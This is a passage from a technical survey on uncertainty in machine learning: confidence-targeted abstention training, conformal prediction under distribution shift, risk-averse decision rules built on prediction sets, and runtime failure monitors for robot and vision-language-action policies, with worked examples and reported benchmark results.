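q − (1 − q) · p/(1 − p) = (q − p)/(1 − p)

which is positive only when q is greater than p. With p = 0.8 a mistake costs 4 points, and with p = 0.9 it costs 9.

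Earlier attempts to train one model to follow any target p had failed. In *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, He, He and colleagues (2026) trace this to how the training algorithm normalizes rewards. The algorithm samples several answers to each question, subtracts the group's average reward from each reward, and divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If half the answers are right and half are wrong, the results are +1 and −1 whether the penalty for a mistake is 4 points or 9, so the model gets almost no signal about the target. The team removed the division and kept the largest penalties from dominating the rest of the training.

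As the target p rose from 0.1 to 0.9, the share of questions that a model with 4 billion parameters then declined rose from about 19% to 49%. Its accuracy on the rest rose from about 68% to 81%, still well short of the 90% requested. The misses were concentrated in certain subjects. The model met every target on school mathematics, but its accuracy on SimpleQA, a test of obscure facts, fell short by an average of 38 percentage points.

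Training with this reward teaches a model to compare q with p, but it can't give the model a good estimate of q for unfamiliar questions. *CALIBER* (2026) describes a similar limit for models trained to report their confidence. Training on mathematics improved calibration on two question sets from other fields, but noticeable errors remained.

### Split conformal prediction, step by step

Conformal prediction turns any model's scores into a set of answers that contains the correct one at a chosen rate, even if those scores aren't calibrated probabilities. *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Conformal Prediction* (Kiyani, Pappas and colleagues, 2025) argues that such sets suit cautious decision-makers, while calibrated probabilities suit those who maximize expected utility.

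Hullman, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making*, describe the most common version, split conformal prediction. With a target error rate α and n labelled examples that the model did not train on, it has three steps:

1. Score each example by how badly the model did on it, for instance 1 minus the probability it gave the correct label.
2. Sort the scores and take the ⌈(1 − α)(n + 1)⌉-th smallest as the threshold, where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up.
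3. For a new input, compute the score that each possible label would have if it were correct, and include every label whose score is no higher than the threshold.

With 99 examples and a 10% error target, the threshold is the 90th smallest score, because 0.9 × 100 = 90. Suppose that score is 0.8. The set then includes every label with a probability of at least 0.2. If the delivery robot's classifier gives "clear path" 0.55, "person" 0.35 and "vehicle" 0.10, the set contains "clear path" and "person".

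The guarantee is

Pr(correct label is in the set) ≥ 1 − α

and the argument for it is short. Assume that the new image is exchangeable with the 99 old ones, meaning that every order in which the 100 could have arrived is equally likely. The score of the new image's correct label is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100, leaving aside ties, so it is among the lowest 90 with probability 90%. Nothing here depends on the classifier being any good. A poor one just produces larger sets.

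This probability is an average over new images and over the random choice of the 99 examples. For a particular group of 99, the true coverage typically differs from 90% by about 3 percentage points. With 9,999 examples, the typical difference is about 0.3 points.

Coverage can also vary between conditions. If one image in seven is taken at dusk, prediction sets that contain the correct label 95% of the time by day and 60% of the time at dusk still meet the 90% target overall. Hullman and colleagues point out that applied papers sometimes describe the guarantee as "personalized", even though it does not apply to individual cases. No method can give useful coverage for every individual input without assumptions about the data. Engineers can get coverage for groups, for example by calibrating separately on dusk images, but they need enough images of each group and have to identify the groups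 in advance.

### Reweighting for a known shift

A new environment breaks exchangeability. Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019) measured the resulting loss of coverage in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, using NASA data on noise from aircraft wing sections. Prediction intervals with a 90% target covered 90.2% of ordinary test cases, but only 82.2% after they resampled the test cases to favour certain conditions. Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues (2026) note in *SAFECAST* that thresholds for robot alarms have the same weakness.

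Their repair gives more weight to the old examples that resemble the new conditions. Each example receives the weight

w(x) = (probability of x in the new conditions) / (probability of x in the old conditions)

and the threshold becomes a weighted quantile of the scores. Suppose 20% of images were wet where the engineers calibrated the robot, and 60% are wet in the new town. Wet images get a weight of 3 and dry ones a weight of 0.5. In the wing test, the correct weights brought coverage back to 90.8%.

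Reweighting also reduces the effective sample size. By a rule of thumb that Tibshirani and colleagues quote, 99 images, 20 of them wet, would be worth only about 50 unweighted images after this weighting. If none of the old images could have been wet, the ratio's denominator is zero for wet images and the method doesn't apply.

The repair assumes that only the mix of inputs has changed, and that the same input still has the same chance of each label. Engineers also need the ratio, which they usually have to estimate from many unlabelled images from the new town. *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction* (2026) points out that there is no fixed new distribution to estimate if an opponent picks the inputs after seeing the weights.

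Choi (2026), in *Conformal Prediction under Exponential-Tilt Joint Shift*, tested an approach that also lets the relation between inputs and labels change, but only in a particular mathematical form. In simulations that matched this form, adjusting the model's predictions as well as the weights made the prediction sets about 30% smaller and kept coverage near its target. In other simulations this adjustment greatly reduced coverage, and on real data it brought no consistent benefit.

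### Covering every distribution within a distance

When engineers cannot say how conditions will change, they can try to bound the size of the change. They pick a distance ρ and raise the threshold until the prediction sets reach the target coverage under every distribution within ρ of the old one. This is the conformal counterpart of distributionally robust training.

Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any event. If ρ limits this distance to 0.05, a shift can lower coverage by at most 5 percentage points. The engineers therefore aim for 95% coverage and use the 95th smallest of their 99 scores, which leaves at least 90% after the worst such shift. If ρ is above 0.1, only a set containing every label is certain to reach 90%, however much data they have.

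Only the distribution of scores has to stay within the limit, so a town could look very different and still meet it. Checking this takes labelled images from the new town. Gibbs and Candès (2021) note in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift* that the standard robust method works without any data for estimating the size of the shift, so ρ has to be chosen some other way.

### Adjusting after every case

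Gibbs and Candès propose learning from mistakes instead. Their method, adaptive conformal inference, keeps a working error level α(t) and changes it after each case:

α(t+1) = α(t) + γ · (α − err(t))

Here α is the target, γ is the step size, and err(t) is 1 if the set missed the correct answer and 0 otherwise. With a target of 0.1 and a step size of 0.05, a miss moves the working level from 0.1 to 0.1 + 0.05 × (0.1 − 1) = 0.055, and a hit moves it to 0.1 + 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.105. With 99 calibration examples, the miss raises the threshold from the 90th smallest score to the 95th, so the next set is likely to be larger. Nine hits undo one miss, so the error rate settles at one in ten.

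If the working level reaches zero, the set includes every answer and cannot miss. Gibbs and Candès use this to prove that, for any sequence of data at all, the error rate over T cases differs from the target by at most

(max(α(1), 1 − α(1)) + γ) / (γT)

In the example this is 19/T, so after 1,000 cases the error rate must be between 8.1% and 11.9%.

They tested the method on forecasts of how much share prices would move each day. For the mortgage company Fannie Mae, a fixed threshold failed badly in the 2008 financial crisis, while the adaptive one's coverage strayed from 90% no more than chance would explain. The paper features four shares on which the fixed threshold clearly failed, but the adaptive method did well on all 12 they examined.

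The guarantee is weaker than it looks because it covers only the average miss rate. A system that returned every label nine times out of ten and an empty set the tenth time would meet the target exactly but be useless. Misses can also cluster. If 160 easy images in a row raise the working level from 0.1 to 0.9, the robot could then miss 20 times in a row before its sets included every label. A smaller step size gives steadier sets but a slower response. With the step size of 0.005 that Gibbs and Candès used, a robot starting at a working level of 0.1 could miss 23 times in a row.

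The method also needs the correct answer after each case. A system that predicts the next day's share price gets that answer a day later, but a robot that turns back from an alley may never observe whether the path was clear.

### How much Knightian uncertainty is left

Suppose a robot calibrated in summer has to operate in snow for the first time. Reweighting can't help, because there are no snowy examples to weight. The robust method needs a limit on how far the scores will move, and that limit is a guess until someone has labelled snowy images. Engineers could do better by measuring the shift in 20 other towns and using the largest as the limit. This assumes that the new town is like the other 20, which may well be reasonable. The robust method handles ambiguity in the same way as a credal set, and its guarantee is only as good as the evidence for the limit.

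Adaptive conformal inference needs no such limit, and *Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) treats it as the remaining option when the shift is arbitrary and unknown. However, it guarantees only a long-run error rate. After the first 100 snowy images, the bound in the example still allows an error rate of 29%. That may be acceptable in trading, where losses can average out over years, but a robot may be destroyed before its errors average out.

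Even the long-run rate is not guaranteed when a situation falls outside the available labels. If a classifier has three labels and none of them fits a horse, a set of all three is still wrong when a horse appears. Ordinary split conformal prediction can still meet its guarantee if horses were as common in the calibration data, because they count among the 10% of errors it allows. The proof for the adaptive method no longer holds, because it assumes that the full set always contains the true label. If horses make up a fifth of what the robot sees, its error rate will be at least 20%, however far the working level falls.

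## Turning a prediction set into an action

A prediction set lists the plausible labels for an image, but a robot whose set contains "clear path" and "person" still has to decide whether to drive on. The right choice depends on how bad each mistake would be and on whether the engineers care about average results or about avoiding bad ones.

### Why calibrated probabilities suit averages

An agent that maximizes expected utility needs probabilities, and calibrated ones are enough. If the delivery robot's forecast of an obstacle is calibrated, its expected loss from driving on matches the average loss from driving on over all images with that forecast. Kiyani and colleagues point out that acting as if a calibrated forecast were true does at least as well, on average, as any other policy based only on the forecast.

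Full calibration is hard to achieve with many labels because the data it needs grows exponentially with the number of labels. Decision calibration is a weaker property that requires forecasts to match observed frequencies only on average over the cases where they lead to the same action. *Robust Decision Making with Partially Calibrated Forecasts* (2025) proves that an agent with decision-calibrated forecasts still gets the best worst-case expected utility by acting as if they were correct. The same forecast can be decision-calibrated for many users with different utilities.

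### A floor under the utility

Some users would rather have a floor, meaning a level of utility that they reach with high probability. Kiyani and colleagues look for a policy a(X) and a floor ν(X) that satisfy

Pr[u(a(X), Y) ≥ ν(X)] ≥ 1 − α

where X is the input, Y is the correct label and α is the permitted error rate. Among all the policies and floors that satisfy this, they want the highest average floor. The highest floor that an action can offer for a given input is its value-at-risk.

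They prove that prediction sets carry all the information this agent needs. Given a set C, it should follow the max-min rule and pick the action with the best worst case inside the set:

a(C) = the action with the highest value of [min over y in C of u(a, y)]

The minimum here is over labels, whereas in maxmin expected utility it is over probability distributions. If C contains the correct label with probability 95%, then with probability at least 95% the action's actual utility is no lower than its minimum over the labels in C.

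*Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification* (Simeone, 2026) gives a short proof that, for a single input, a well-chosen prediction set lets an agent achieve the same best 95% utility floor as the full probabilities. If an action's utility is at or above some floor with at least 95% probability, the labels for which this holds form a set with at least 95% coverage. The action's worst utility within that set is no lower than the floor.

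Kiyani and colleagues tested the idea on chest X-rays with these utilities:

| Correct label | No action | Antibiotics | Quarantine | More tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 10 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Pneumonia | 0 | 10 | 3 | 7 |
| COVID-19 | 0 | 3 | 10 | 8 |
| Lung opacity | 1 | 4 | 4 | 10 |

If the set contains only "normal", the max-min rule selects "no action", which has a worst-case utility of 10. If the set also contains "COVID-19", the worst-case utility is 0 for no action, 2 for antibiotics or quarantine, and 4 for more tests, so the rule selects more tests. With this table, it does so for every set of two or more labels.

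### Shaping the set to the decision

Ordinary conformal methods choose labels without considering what anyone will do with them. The algorithm that Kiyani and colleagues propose, risk-averse calibration (RAC), builds the set around the action:

1. For each possible coverage level t, use the classifier's probabilities to find the highest floor that any action reaches with probability at least t. Call this floor θ(t).
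2. Choose the t that maximizes θ(t) + β · t, where β is a reward for coverage and is the same for every input.
3. Put into the set every label for which the chosen action's utility is at least θ(t).
4. Use held-out examples to find the smallest β for which the sets contain the correct label at the target rate.

In the last step, the algorithm tries each possible label for the new input and counts the input with that label as one more example. This gives the usual conformal guarantee, but a poor classifier leads to lower floors.

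Suppose half of all X-rays have a 0.9 probability of being normal and the other half have a 0.5 probability. Aiming for 95% coverage on each X-ray would mean ordering more tests for every patient, with a floor of 4. With β = 30, RAC instead recommends no action for the first half, where the set {normal} has 90% coverage and a floor of 10. It recommends more tests for the second half, where the set of all four labels has 100% coverage and a floor of 4. The average coverage is still 95%, but the average floor rises to 7.

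In the experiment, the classifier Inception-v3 supplied the probabilities. Kiyani and colleagues compared RAC with three other conformal methods, all using the max-min rule, and with a policy that maximized expected utility using decision-calibrated forecasts. RAC gave the highest average floor at every error rate. The expected-utility policy had the highest average utility, but it recommended no action for over 60% of COVID-19 patients. With α = 0.02, RAC reduced that share to below 10%, and its average utility was less than 5% lower than the expected-utility policy's.

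Another experiment used MovieLens, a collection of film ratings from 1 to 5. Recommending a film had a utility of its rating minus 3, and not recommending it had a utility of 0. With α = 0.05, RAC recommended 75% fewer of the films that users rated 1 or 2, but its average utility was 15% lower.

These results show a trade-off rather than a fault in expected utility. If leaving COVID-19 untreated is much worse than the table implies, the designers could lower the utility of that outcome from 0 to −50, and a policy that maximizes expected utility would also order more tests.

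### When the worst outcome is outside the set

The max-min rule takes no account of labels outside the set, however bad they would be. Wang and Dobriban (2026), in *Optimal Decision-Making Based on Prediction Sets*, consider an agent that minimizes expected loss instead. It scores each action by the worst loss inside the set, plus the permitted error rate times any excess loss outside it:

L(a) = in(a) + α · max{out(a) − in(a), 0}

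The terms in(a) and out(a) are the largest losses action a can incur for labels inside and outside the set. The formula gives the highest expected loss under any distribution that assigns the set a probability of at least 1 − α. If the worst label is outside the set, the worst-case distribution puts probability α on that label and 1 − α on the worst label inside.

Suppose a car's prediction set is {clear road}, with 95% coverage, and the only other label is "pedestrian":

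| Action | Loss if clear | Loss if pedestrian | Max-min score | Wang and Dobriban's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drive on | 0 | 1,000 | 0 | 0 + 0.05 × 1,000 = 50 |
| Brake | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |

Each rule picks the action with the lowest score, so the car drives on under the max-min rule and brakes under Wang and Dobriban's. Braking seems right if a pedestrian really could be there one time in twenty. But at 95% coverage, the car would also brake if the set were {pedestrian} or contained both labels, so it would never move. It can drive on only if the permitted error rate is below 0.5%. At 99.9% coverage, driving on scores 1 and braking still scores 5. Ordinary conformal prediction needs at least 999 calibration examples to reach 99.9% coverage without putting every label in every set, and more sets would then contain "pedestrian".

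Wang and Dobriban's algorithm, risk-optimal conformal prediction (ROCP), builds its sets in much the same way as RAC. The main difference is that it replaces the floor with

t · (the loss that the action stays within with probability t) + (1 − t) · (the action's largest possible loss)

and looks for the action that makes this as small as possible.

They repeated the X-ray experiment over 20 random splits of the data, with losses equal to 10 minus the utilities above. ROCP's worst-case scores were close to RAC's. ROCP made fewer critical mistakes than RAC, meaning the worst possible action for a patient's condition, but its average loss was slightly higher. They then multiplied the losses from serious mistakes by ten, so that taking no action on COVID-19 carried a loss of 100. As α grew, RAC's average loss rose sharply, while ROCP's stayed nearly as low as the expected-utility policy's, and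 ROCP made almost no critical mistakes.

Part of this success comes from the loss table. With the set {normal}, taking no action scores 100α and ordering more tests scores 6. Once α is above 0.06, ordering more tests has the lowest score for every set. At those error rates, ROCP avoids critical mistakes by ordering more tests for every patient, whatever the X-ray shows.

A second experiment used BDD100K, a collection of driving images. A pretrained object detector estimated whether there was a hazard close ahead, to the left or to the right. The possible actions were to keep going, stop, or turn either way. The loss was 60 for a collision and 6 for an unnecessary stop. ROCP matched or beat every baseline on worst-case score and average loss at all the error rates tested, while RAC's average loss began to rise once α passed about 0.03.

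The rules can favor different actions when the left side is clear throughout the prediction set but the road ahead may or may not be blocked. Turning left has a loss of at most 5 within this set, so it is better than stopping under the max-min rule. Wang and Dobriban's rule adds 60α for the chance of an unseen vehicle on the left, which makes stopping better once α is above about 0.017. They call this a toy experiment, and it used single images, so the car's actions did not affect later observations.

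Their objective seems better for robots near people, because under the max-min rule the car would keep driving whether the loss assigned to hitting the pedestrian was 1,000 or a million.

### When a person makes the decision

A doctor or remote operator who sees a prediction set may not use either rule. Hullman and colleagues examined this in a theoretical paper that draws on earlier experiments. In an image-labelling study, some people picked a label themselves and then checked whether it was in the set, while others used the set as a shortlist. Clinicians in another study described using sets to rule out conditions that would make a treatment dangerous, or to identify patients who should stay in hospital.

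A prediction set does not show which of its labels is more likely. Suppose a doctor gives conditions A, B and C probabilities of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6, and then sees the set {B, C} with 95% coverage. The doctor might divide the 95% in proportion to the original probabilities, giving B about 63% and C about 32%. Another doctor might treat B and C as equally likely, and a third might choose the treatment with the best worst case. To update correctly by Bayes' theorem, a doctor would need to know how often the set {B, C} appears with each condition, and the coverage guarantee does not provide that. Hullman and colleagues conclude that no single way of using a prediction set is best for someone who wants good average results.

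In experiments, prediction sets have helped people only a little. In one study, their advantage over a list of the top labels with confidence scores was largest when the images were unfamiliar, but even then people's accuracy differed by only 4 percentage points.

The usefulness of a prediction set also depends on the person's skill. *Conformal Prediction for Long-Tailed Classification* (2025) simulates an expert who always recognises the correct label if it is in the set, and a guesser who picks from the set at random. The expert's accuracy equals the coverage, however large the set is. With ten labels in each set and 95% coverage, the guesser would be right 9.5% of the time.

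Real experts may find large sets misleading. *Validation of conformal prediction in cervical atypia classification* compared prediction sets with several experts' labels for the same cervical samples. The sets reliably contained the correct class but often included unlikely ones.

A doctor who has examined the patient may also have information that the model lacks. Hullman and colleagues warn that even a calibrated probability can then worsen the doctor's decision if the doctor trusts it over their own better evidence.

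### An average guarantee for a single decision

Conformal coverage holds on average, but a robot or doctor acts on one case at a time. In the example with two groups of X-rays, coverage averaged 95% but was only 90% for the patients who received no treatment. Wang and Dobriban derived their rule by assuming that coverage holds for every input, although their algorithm guarantees it only on average. If coverage falls to 60% at dusk, the expected loss from driving on when the set is {clear road} could be 400 instead of 50.

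*Conformal Risk-Averse Decision Making with Action Conditional Guarantee* (Zhu, Kiyani et al., 2026) reduces the problem by requiring 95% coverage separately among the cases that receive each action. Its algorithm, AC-RAC, sets a different coverage reward for each action. On the X-ray task, it was the only method tested that met the target for every action. It recommended quarantine for 2.7% of patients, while RAC never did. AC-RAC's average floor was slightly lower than RAC's, and its sets were slightly larger, averaging 3.37 of the four labels compared with 3.25.

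This is an improvement, but the guarantee is still an average over everyone who receives the same action. It also applies only to a finite list of actions. Engineers could divide a steering angle into steps to get such a list, but they would need a lot of calibration data to avoid overly cautious sets for actions that the robot rarely takes.

Coverage is harder to define when the action changes the outcome. For example, whether a pedestrian steps back may depend on whether the robot sounds its horn. *Prediction Sets for Counterfactual Decisions* (Zheng and Jin, 2026) therefore gives each action its own prediction set. Even if each set has 95% coverage, the chosen action's set could miss the outcome up to 10% of the time when there are two actions. This is because a set that wrongly leaves out a bad outcome makes its action look safer, so the max-min rule may tend to choose actions whose sets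 are wrong.

Zheng and Jin instead require 95% coverage for the outcome of whichever action the rule selects. In simulations and a real email-marketing experiment, their method met this target and achieved higher utility than existing approaches. The method needs records of what happened after each kind of action, and a robot may have few for dangerous manoeuvres.

All of these methods also require the utilities or losses in advance. If the loss from braking were 60 instead of 5 because a lorry was close behind, the car would drive on under Wang and Dobriban's rule as well. RAC and ROCP also use these numbers to build the sets, so engineers who change a loss have to recalibrate. Kiyani and colleagues leave open how well RAC works when the utilities are wrong, and whether it could work from a ranking of actions alone.

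Even the "worst loss outside the set" is only the worst among the labels the designers listed. If they did not list "horse", the chance of hitting a horse has no effect on the decision.

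## Detecting a robot's failure while it acts

A runtime monitor checks a robot's behavior while it works and raises an alarm when failure looks likely. Warning signs include plans that shift from one moment to the next and a lack of progress. A horse in the path may cause these signs even if the robot has no label for horses. Researchers have tested most recent monitors on robot arms that push, stack or fold things, because failures in these tasks are common enough to count.

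### Why checking single images is not enough

A robot's mistake affects what its camera sees next, whereas a classifier's mistake on one photograph has no effect on the next. Suppose a gripper is 1 mm off course and the error grows by 5% at every step. After 50 steps it is about 11 mm off and misses the handle of a cup, even though no single image along the way looked unusual. An out-of-distribution (OOD) detector that scores images one at a time can miss this failure. It can also raise an alarm in an unfamiliar scene that the robot handles well.

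Failure is also hard to detect because a robot's policy can produce widely differing actions even when the robot is not in trouble. Many robot arms learn by imitation: people demonstrate a task, and a neural network learns to produce similar movements. A generative policy learns a distribution of movements and samples from it. One common type, the diffusion policy, starts from random numbers and refines them into a short sequence of actions. If half the demonstrators steered left around an obstacle and half steered right, the policy's samples may go either way. Both routes avoid the obstacle, although their average would hit it.

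Vision-language-action models (VLAs) are large policies that take camera images and a written instruction, such as "put the cube in the bowl", and output movements. Developers usually start from a model already trained on images and text, then train it on many robot tasks. *SAFE* (Gu, Ju and colleagues, 2025) puts the success rates of recent VLAs at 80–90% on tasks they were trained for and 30–60% on new ones.

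In the tests below, the detection rate is the share of failed runs in which the monitor raised an alarm at any point. The false-alarm rate is the same share for successful runs. Balanced accuracy is the average of the detection rate and the share of successful runs with no alarm, so a monitor that always or never raises an alarm scores 0.5.

### Sentinel: comparing successive plans

*Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies* (Agia, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) introduced Sentinel, which runs two detectors side by side. It needs only a few successful runs and a description of the task.

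One of them, called STAC, checks whether successive plans agree. Suppose the policy plans 16 steps, carries out 8 and then plans again. The last 8 steps of the old plan cover the same period as the first 8 of the new one. STAC samples many versions of each plan and measures the distance between the two distributions over the shared steps. Comparing one sample of each would not work, because one might go left and the other right by chance. STAC then adds up the distances:

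η(t) = D(1) + D(2) + … + D(t)

Here D(i) is the distance between plan i and the plan after it. STAC raises an alarm when the total passes a threshold, usually the 95th percentile of the totals from successful runs. If new successful runs are exchangeable with the old ones and there are enough old ones, the false alarm rate is at most about 5%, by the ranking argument behind conformal prediction. The team had only ten successful runs for its test on a real robot, so a new success would have a 1 in 11 chance (about 9%) of exceeding even the highest total.

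STAC can't detect a robot that is confidently doing the wrong thing, such as standing still or putting an object in the wrong place, because the robot's plans agree. The other detector therefore asks a vision-language model, which answers questions about images, whether the robot is failing. The detector gives the model the video so far, the task, the time elapsed and the time limit. GPT-4o took 14 seconds on average to reply, which is too slow to prevent a collision but acceptable for a robot that has stalled.

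*Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (Agia, 2026) reports tests on diffusion policies. In one simulated task, two mobile arms closed a box whose size or shape was sometimes not in the demonstrations. In a real-world task, a mobile arm pushed a chair from unfamiliar starting positions.

| Task | Detector | Failures detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box, simulated | STAC | 99% | 6% |
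| Box, simulated | Vision-language model | 77% | 9% |
| Box, simulated | Sentinel (either alarm) | 100% | 13% |
| Chair, real | STAC | 8 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Chair, real | Vision-language model | 9 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Chair, real | Sentinel (either alarm) | 10 of 10 | 1 of 10 |

The box failures in the table were mostly erratic, the kind STAC is suited to detecting. In other simulated tests, the robot mostly stalled or drifted, and STAC alone caught only 44% of failures, while Sentinel caught 93%. The chair results come from very few runs. Ten detections out of ten are still consistent with a miss rate of up to 26%, by the same calculation used earlier for clean ramp crossings.

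In the box task, the policy still closed 41% of the boxes with unfamiliar dimensions. Three detectors that compared embeddings of the camera images with those from successful runs raised false alarms on all of these successes, while STAC did so on 7%.

Sentinel gives little or no advance warning. Agia says Sentinel aims to detect failures as they happen rather than predict them. On the chair task, its alarms came an average of 9.6 seconds into the run.

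### FIPER: waiting for two signs of trouble

STAC's running total can only grow, and failed runs tend to last longer than successful ones. Römer, Kobras and colleagues (2025), in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, found that monitors with running totals detected failures mainly by the length of the run, and therefore late. Their own monitor, FIPER, scores only a recent window of steps. It learns only from successful runs and raises an alarm when two warning signs appear together.

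One sign that a robot is failing is a series of unfamiliar observations. FIPER uses two neural networks to score how unfamiliar each observation is. The first has fixed random weights, and the second learns to reproduce the first one's outputs on images from successful runs. Their outputs differ more on images unlike the ones the second network trained on, so the score is the size of the difference.

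The other sign is the lack of a clear plan, which FIPER measures by entropy. Suppose it samples 32 plans and sorts the gripper's planned positions into bins. If the policy has two definite options, with 16 positions in one bin on the left and 16 in one on the right, the entropy is 1 bit. If it has no definite option and the positions are spread evenly over eight neighbouring bins, the entropy is 3 bits, even though they lie closer together.

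Römer and colleagues tested FIPER on three simulated tasks (sorting blocks, stacking blocks and pushing a T-shaped object) and two real ones (folding a rope into a pretzel and pushing Sentinel's chair). They used 50 successful runs for each simulated task and 10 for each real one. The results depended heavily on how they combined the signs and set the thresholds:

| Alarm when | Threshold | Failures detected | False alarms | Average alarm time, as a share of the time limit |
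|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both signs appear | Set separately at each moment | 91% | 35% | 30% |
| Both signs appear | Band for the whole run | 72% | 16% | 47% |
| Either sign appears | Set separately at each moment | 100% | 95% | 2% |
| Either sign appears | One constant value | 93% | 57% | 20% |

The team recommends the version in the top row, but its false-alarm rate is not guaranteed. If a successful run had a 5% chance of crossing the threshold at each of 20 independent moments, it would cross it at least once 64% of the time.

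The band avoids this problem. Some of the successful runs supply the average score and typical spread at each moment. For each remaining run, the monitor finds the score's largest rise above the average, in units of that spread. A high percentile of these values sets the width of the band. Because each run contributes a single number, the ranking argument covers the whole run. The bands in the test had false-alarm targets between 1% and 10%, but the actual rate was 16%, probably because many of the successful test runs took place in altered scenes, while all the calibration runs took place in normal ones.

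FIPER's balanced accuracy was highest on the chair task (0.96) and lowest on block sorting (0.66). The alarm times are measured from the start of the task, so although they look early, they do not show whether the alarm came before or after things went wrong.

### SAFE: learning from failed runs

Sentinel and FIPER need no examples of failure, so nobody has to list the ways a robot might fail or record failed runs. They still rely on a failure showing up as conflicting plans, a lack of progress on video, or unfamiliar images combined with uncertainty about which action to take. A monitor trained on failed runs can learn which signals matter, but only from the failures in its training data.

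SAFE takes this approach with VLAs. Gu and colleagues plotted the internal features a VLA computes as it works and found that failing runs from different tasks tended to end up in the same region, so they trained a network of only one or two layers to turn the features into a failure score. Training needs only the final outcome of each run, and it pushes scores down throughout successful runs and up throughout failed ones. SAFE raises an alarm when the score leaves a whole-run band like FIPER's, calibrated on successful runs. SAFE adds less than a millisecond to each decision.

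The team tested SAFE with three VLAs in two simulators, LIBERO and SimplerEnv, and held some tasks out of the training data. They measured AUROC, which here is the chance that a failed run reaches a higher peak score than a successful one. The simpler version of SAFE averaged 0.81 on the training tasks. On the held-out tasks it averaged 0.78, compared with 0.74 for the best alternative. It also did best on a real Franka arm, in a test with 30 successful and 30 failed runs of each of 13 tasks, three of them held out.

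STAC did much worse with some of these larger models. On held-out LIBERO tasks with the VLA π0, its AUROC was 0.48, no better than guessing. But sampling plans from a large VLA is slow, so Gu and colleagues gave STAC 10 samples at each step instead of the 256 in its original test.

The false-alarm guarantee does not carry over to new tasks, because the band came from the training tasks. Successful runs of a new task might normally have higher scores.

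### ReAP: forecasting the next movement

An arm that is about to knock over a bottle can look perfectly normal a moment beforehand. Liu, Qing and colleagues (2026), in *ReAP*, therefore built a monitor that also estimates what the proposed movement will lead to. The monitor works in four steps:

1. A detector learns from camera images of successful and failed runs. It reduces each observation to a short list of numbers and turns the list into a risk score. The target score is 0 throughout a successful run and rises steadily from 0 to 1 over a failed one.
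2. A predictor takes the current list and the next few proposed actions, usually ten, and estimates what the list will be after the robot has carried them out.
3. The detector's scoring layer turns this predicted list into a forecast risk.
4. The monitor raises an alarm if either the current risk or the forecast risk crosses its own threshold.

The team tested whether the forecast depends on the proposed actions by replacing them with actions from another run of the same task. The predictor's balanced accuracy fell from 0.764 to 0.665.

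Liu and colleagues also ran the older monitors on the same simulated runs and estimated when each failure began. The table gives results for LIBERO-10, a set of ten long tasks. The false-alarm rates follow from the reported detection counts and balanced accuracies, and the last column is a share of the run's length:

| VLA | Monitor | Failures detected | False alarms | Average alarm, relative to the start of failure |
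|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0 | STAC | 94% | 78% | 7.6% before |
| π0 | FIPER | 85% | 12% | 17.7% after |
| π0 | SAFE | 84% | 11% | 1.9% after |
| π0 | ReAP | 78% | 5% | 4.5% before |
| OpenVLA | FIPER | 68% | 7% | 48.7% after |
| OpenVLA | SAFE | 49% | 12% | 5.0% after |
| OpenVLA | ReAP | 81% | 27% | 8.1% before |

Failed runs lasted 535 frames, so ReAP's average lead was about 24 frames with π0 and 43 with OpenVLA. STAC raised alarms even earlier, but they are of little use because it also flagged most successful runs. The timings are approximate because a vision-language model, Qwen3.5-9B, estimated when each failure began. They also exclude failures a monitor missed.

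The comparison is a little unfair to SAFE because Liu and colleagues trained it with their own gradually rising target. When they used a simpler label, marking every step of a failed run as 1, SAFE's balanced accuracy on OpenVLA rose from 0.687 to 0.797, above ReAP's 0.770. But its average alarm then came 93% of the way through the run, counting a missed failure as an alarm at the end. ReAP's main advantage is therefore earlier warning rather than greater accuracy.

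On a pair of real robot arms, ReAP's balanced accuracy was 0.71 for folding cloth, 0.90 for stacking plates and 0.80 for picking up cubes, with 40 test runs of each task. It was the best monitor or tied for best on all three. Forecasting added about 14 milliseconds to each decision. The team recorded the alarms but let the robot carry on, so the test does not show how many failures a warning could have prevented.

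Two monitors from 2026, Foresight and ContactGuard, also forecast the results of proposed actions. ContactGuard checks when the gripper is about to close, while ReAP checks throughout the run.

### When the scene changes

Rajaprakash and colleagues calibrated SAFE in one set of conditions and tested it in others, with new objects, clutter, different lighting, changed starting positions and reworded instructions. They scored it by F1, which combines the share of failures detected with the share of alarms that are correct, and is 1 for a perfect monitor.

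On a real Franka arm running π0, SAFE had an average F1 of 0.41. Raising an alarm on every run would have scored 0.73, because about 58% of the runs failed. With a false-alarm target of 10%, SAFE's F1 was 0.17, so it must have missed most of the failures.

The team's remedy, SAFECAST, is to alter scenes on purpose. They put a soft toy or a marker pen on the table, changed the background or reworded the instruction, and then had the robot attempt the task again. They added these runs to both the training and the calibration data:

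| Test | Alarm on every run | SAFE | SAFECAST |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0, simulated | 0.53 | 0.71 | 0.75 |
| OpenVLA, simulated | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| π0, real arm | 0.73 | 0.41 | 0.54 |
| π0-FAST, real arm | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.81 |

SAFECAST improved every score, but on the real arm with π0 it closed less than half the gap between SAFE and a permanent alarm. These scores are averages over strict and loose thresholds, but even at the loosest threshold SAFECAST reached only 0.67 in that test. A permanent alarm would be useless in practice, but it gets a high F1 when most runs fail because F1 does not count successful runs that are correctly left alone. SAFECAST also separated failed runs from successful ones better than SAFE in all four settings, though the difference for OpenVLA was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

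In simulation, adding changes in lighting, table surface and grammar to the training mostly gave worse results than training with only extra objects and simple rewordings. Rajaprakash and colleagues acknowledge that detection may still get worse when a change is unlike those in the altered scenes, and that their method does not restore the conformal guarantee.

On the real arm, a detector trained entirely in simulation and calibrated on altered real scenes had an F1 of 0.52, compared with 0.48 for one trained and calibrated only on the smaller set of real runs.

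### New failures and new instances of old ones

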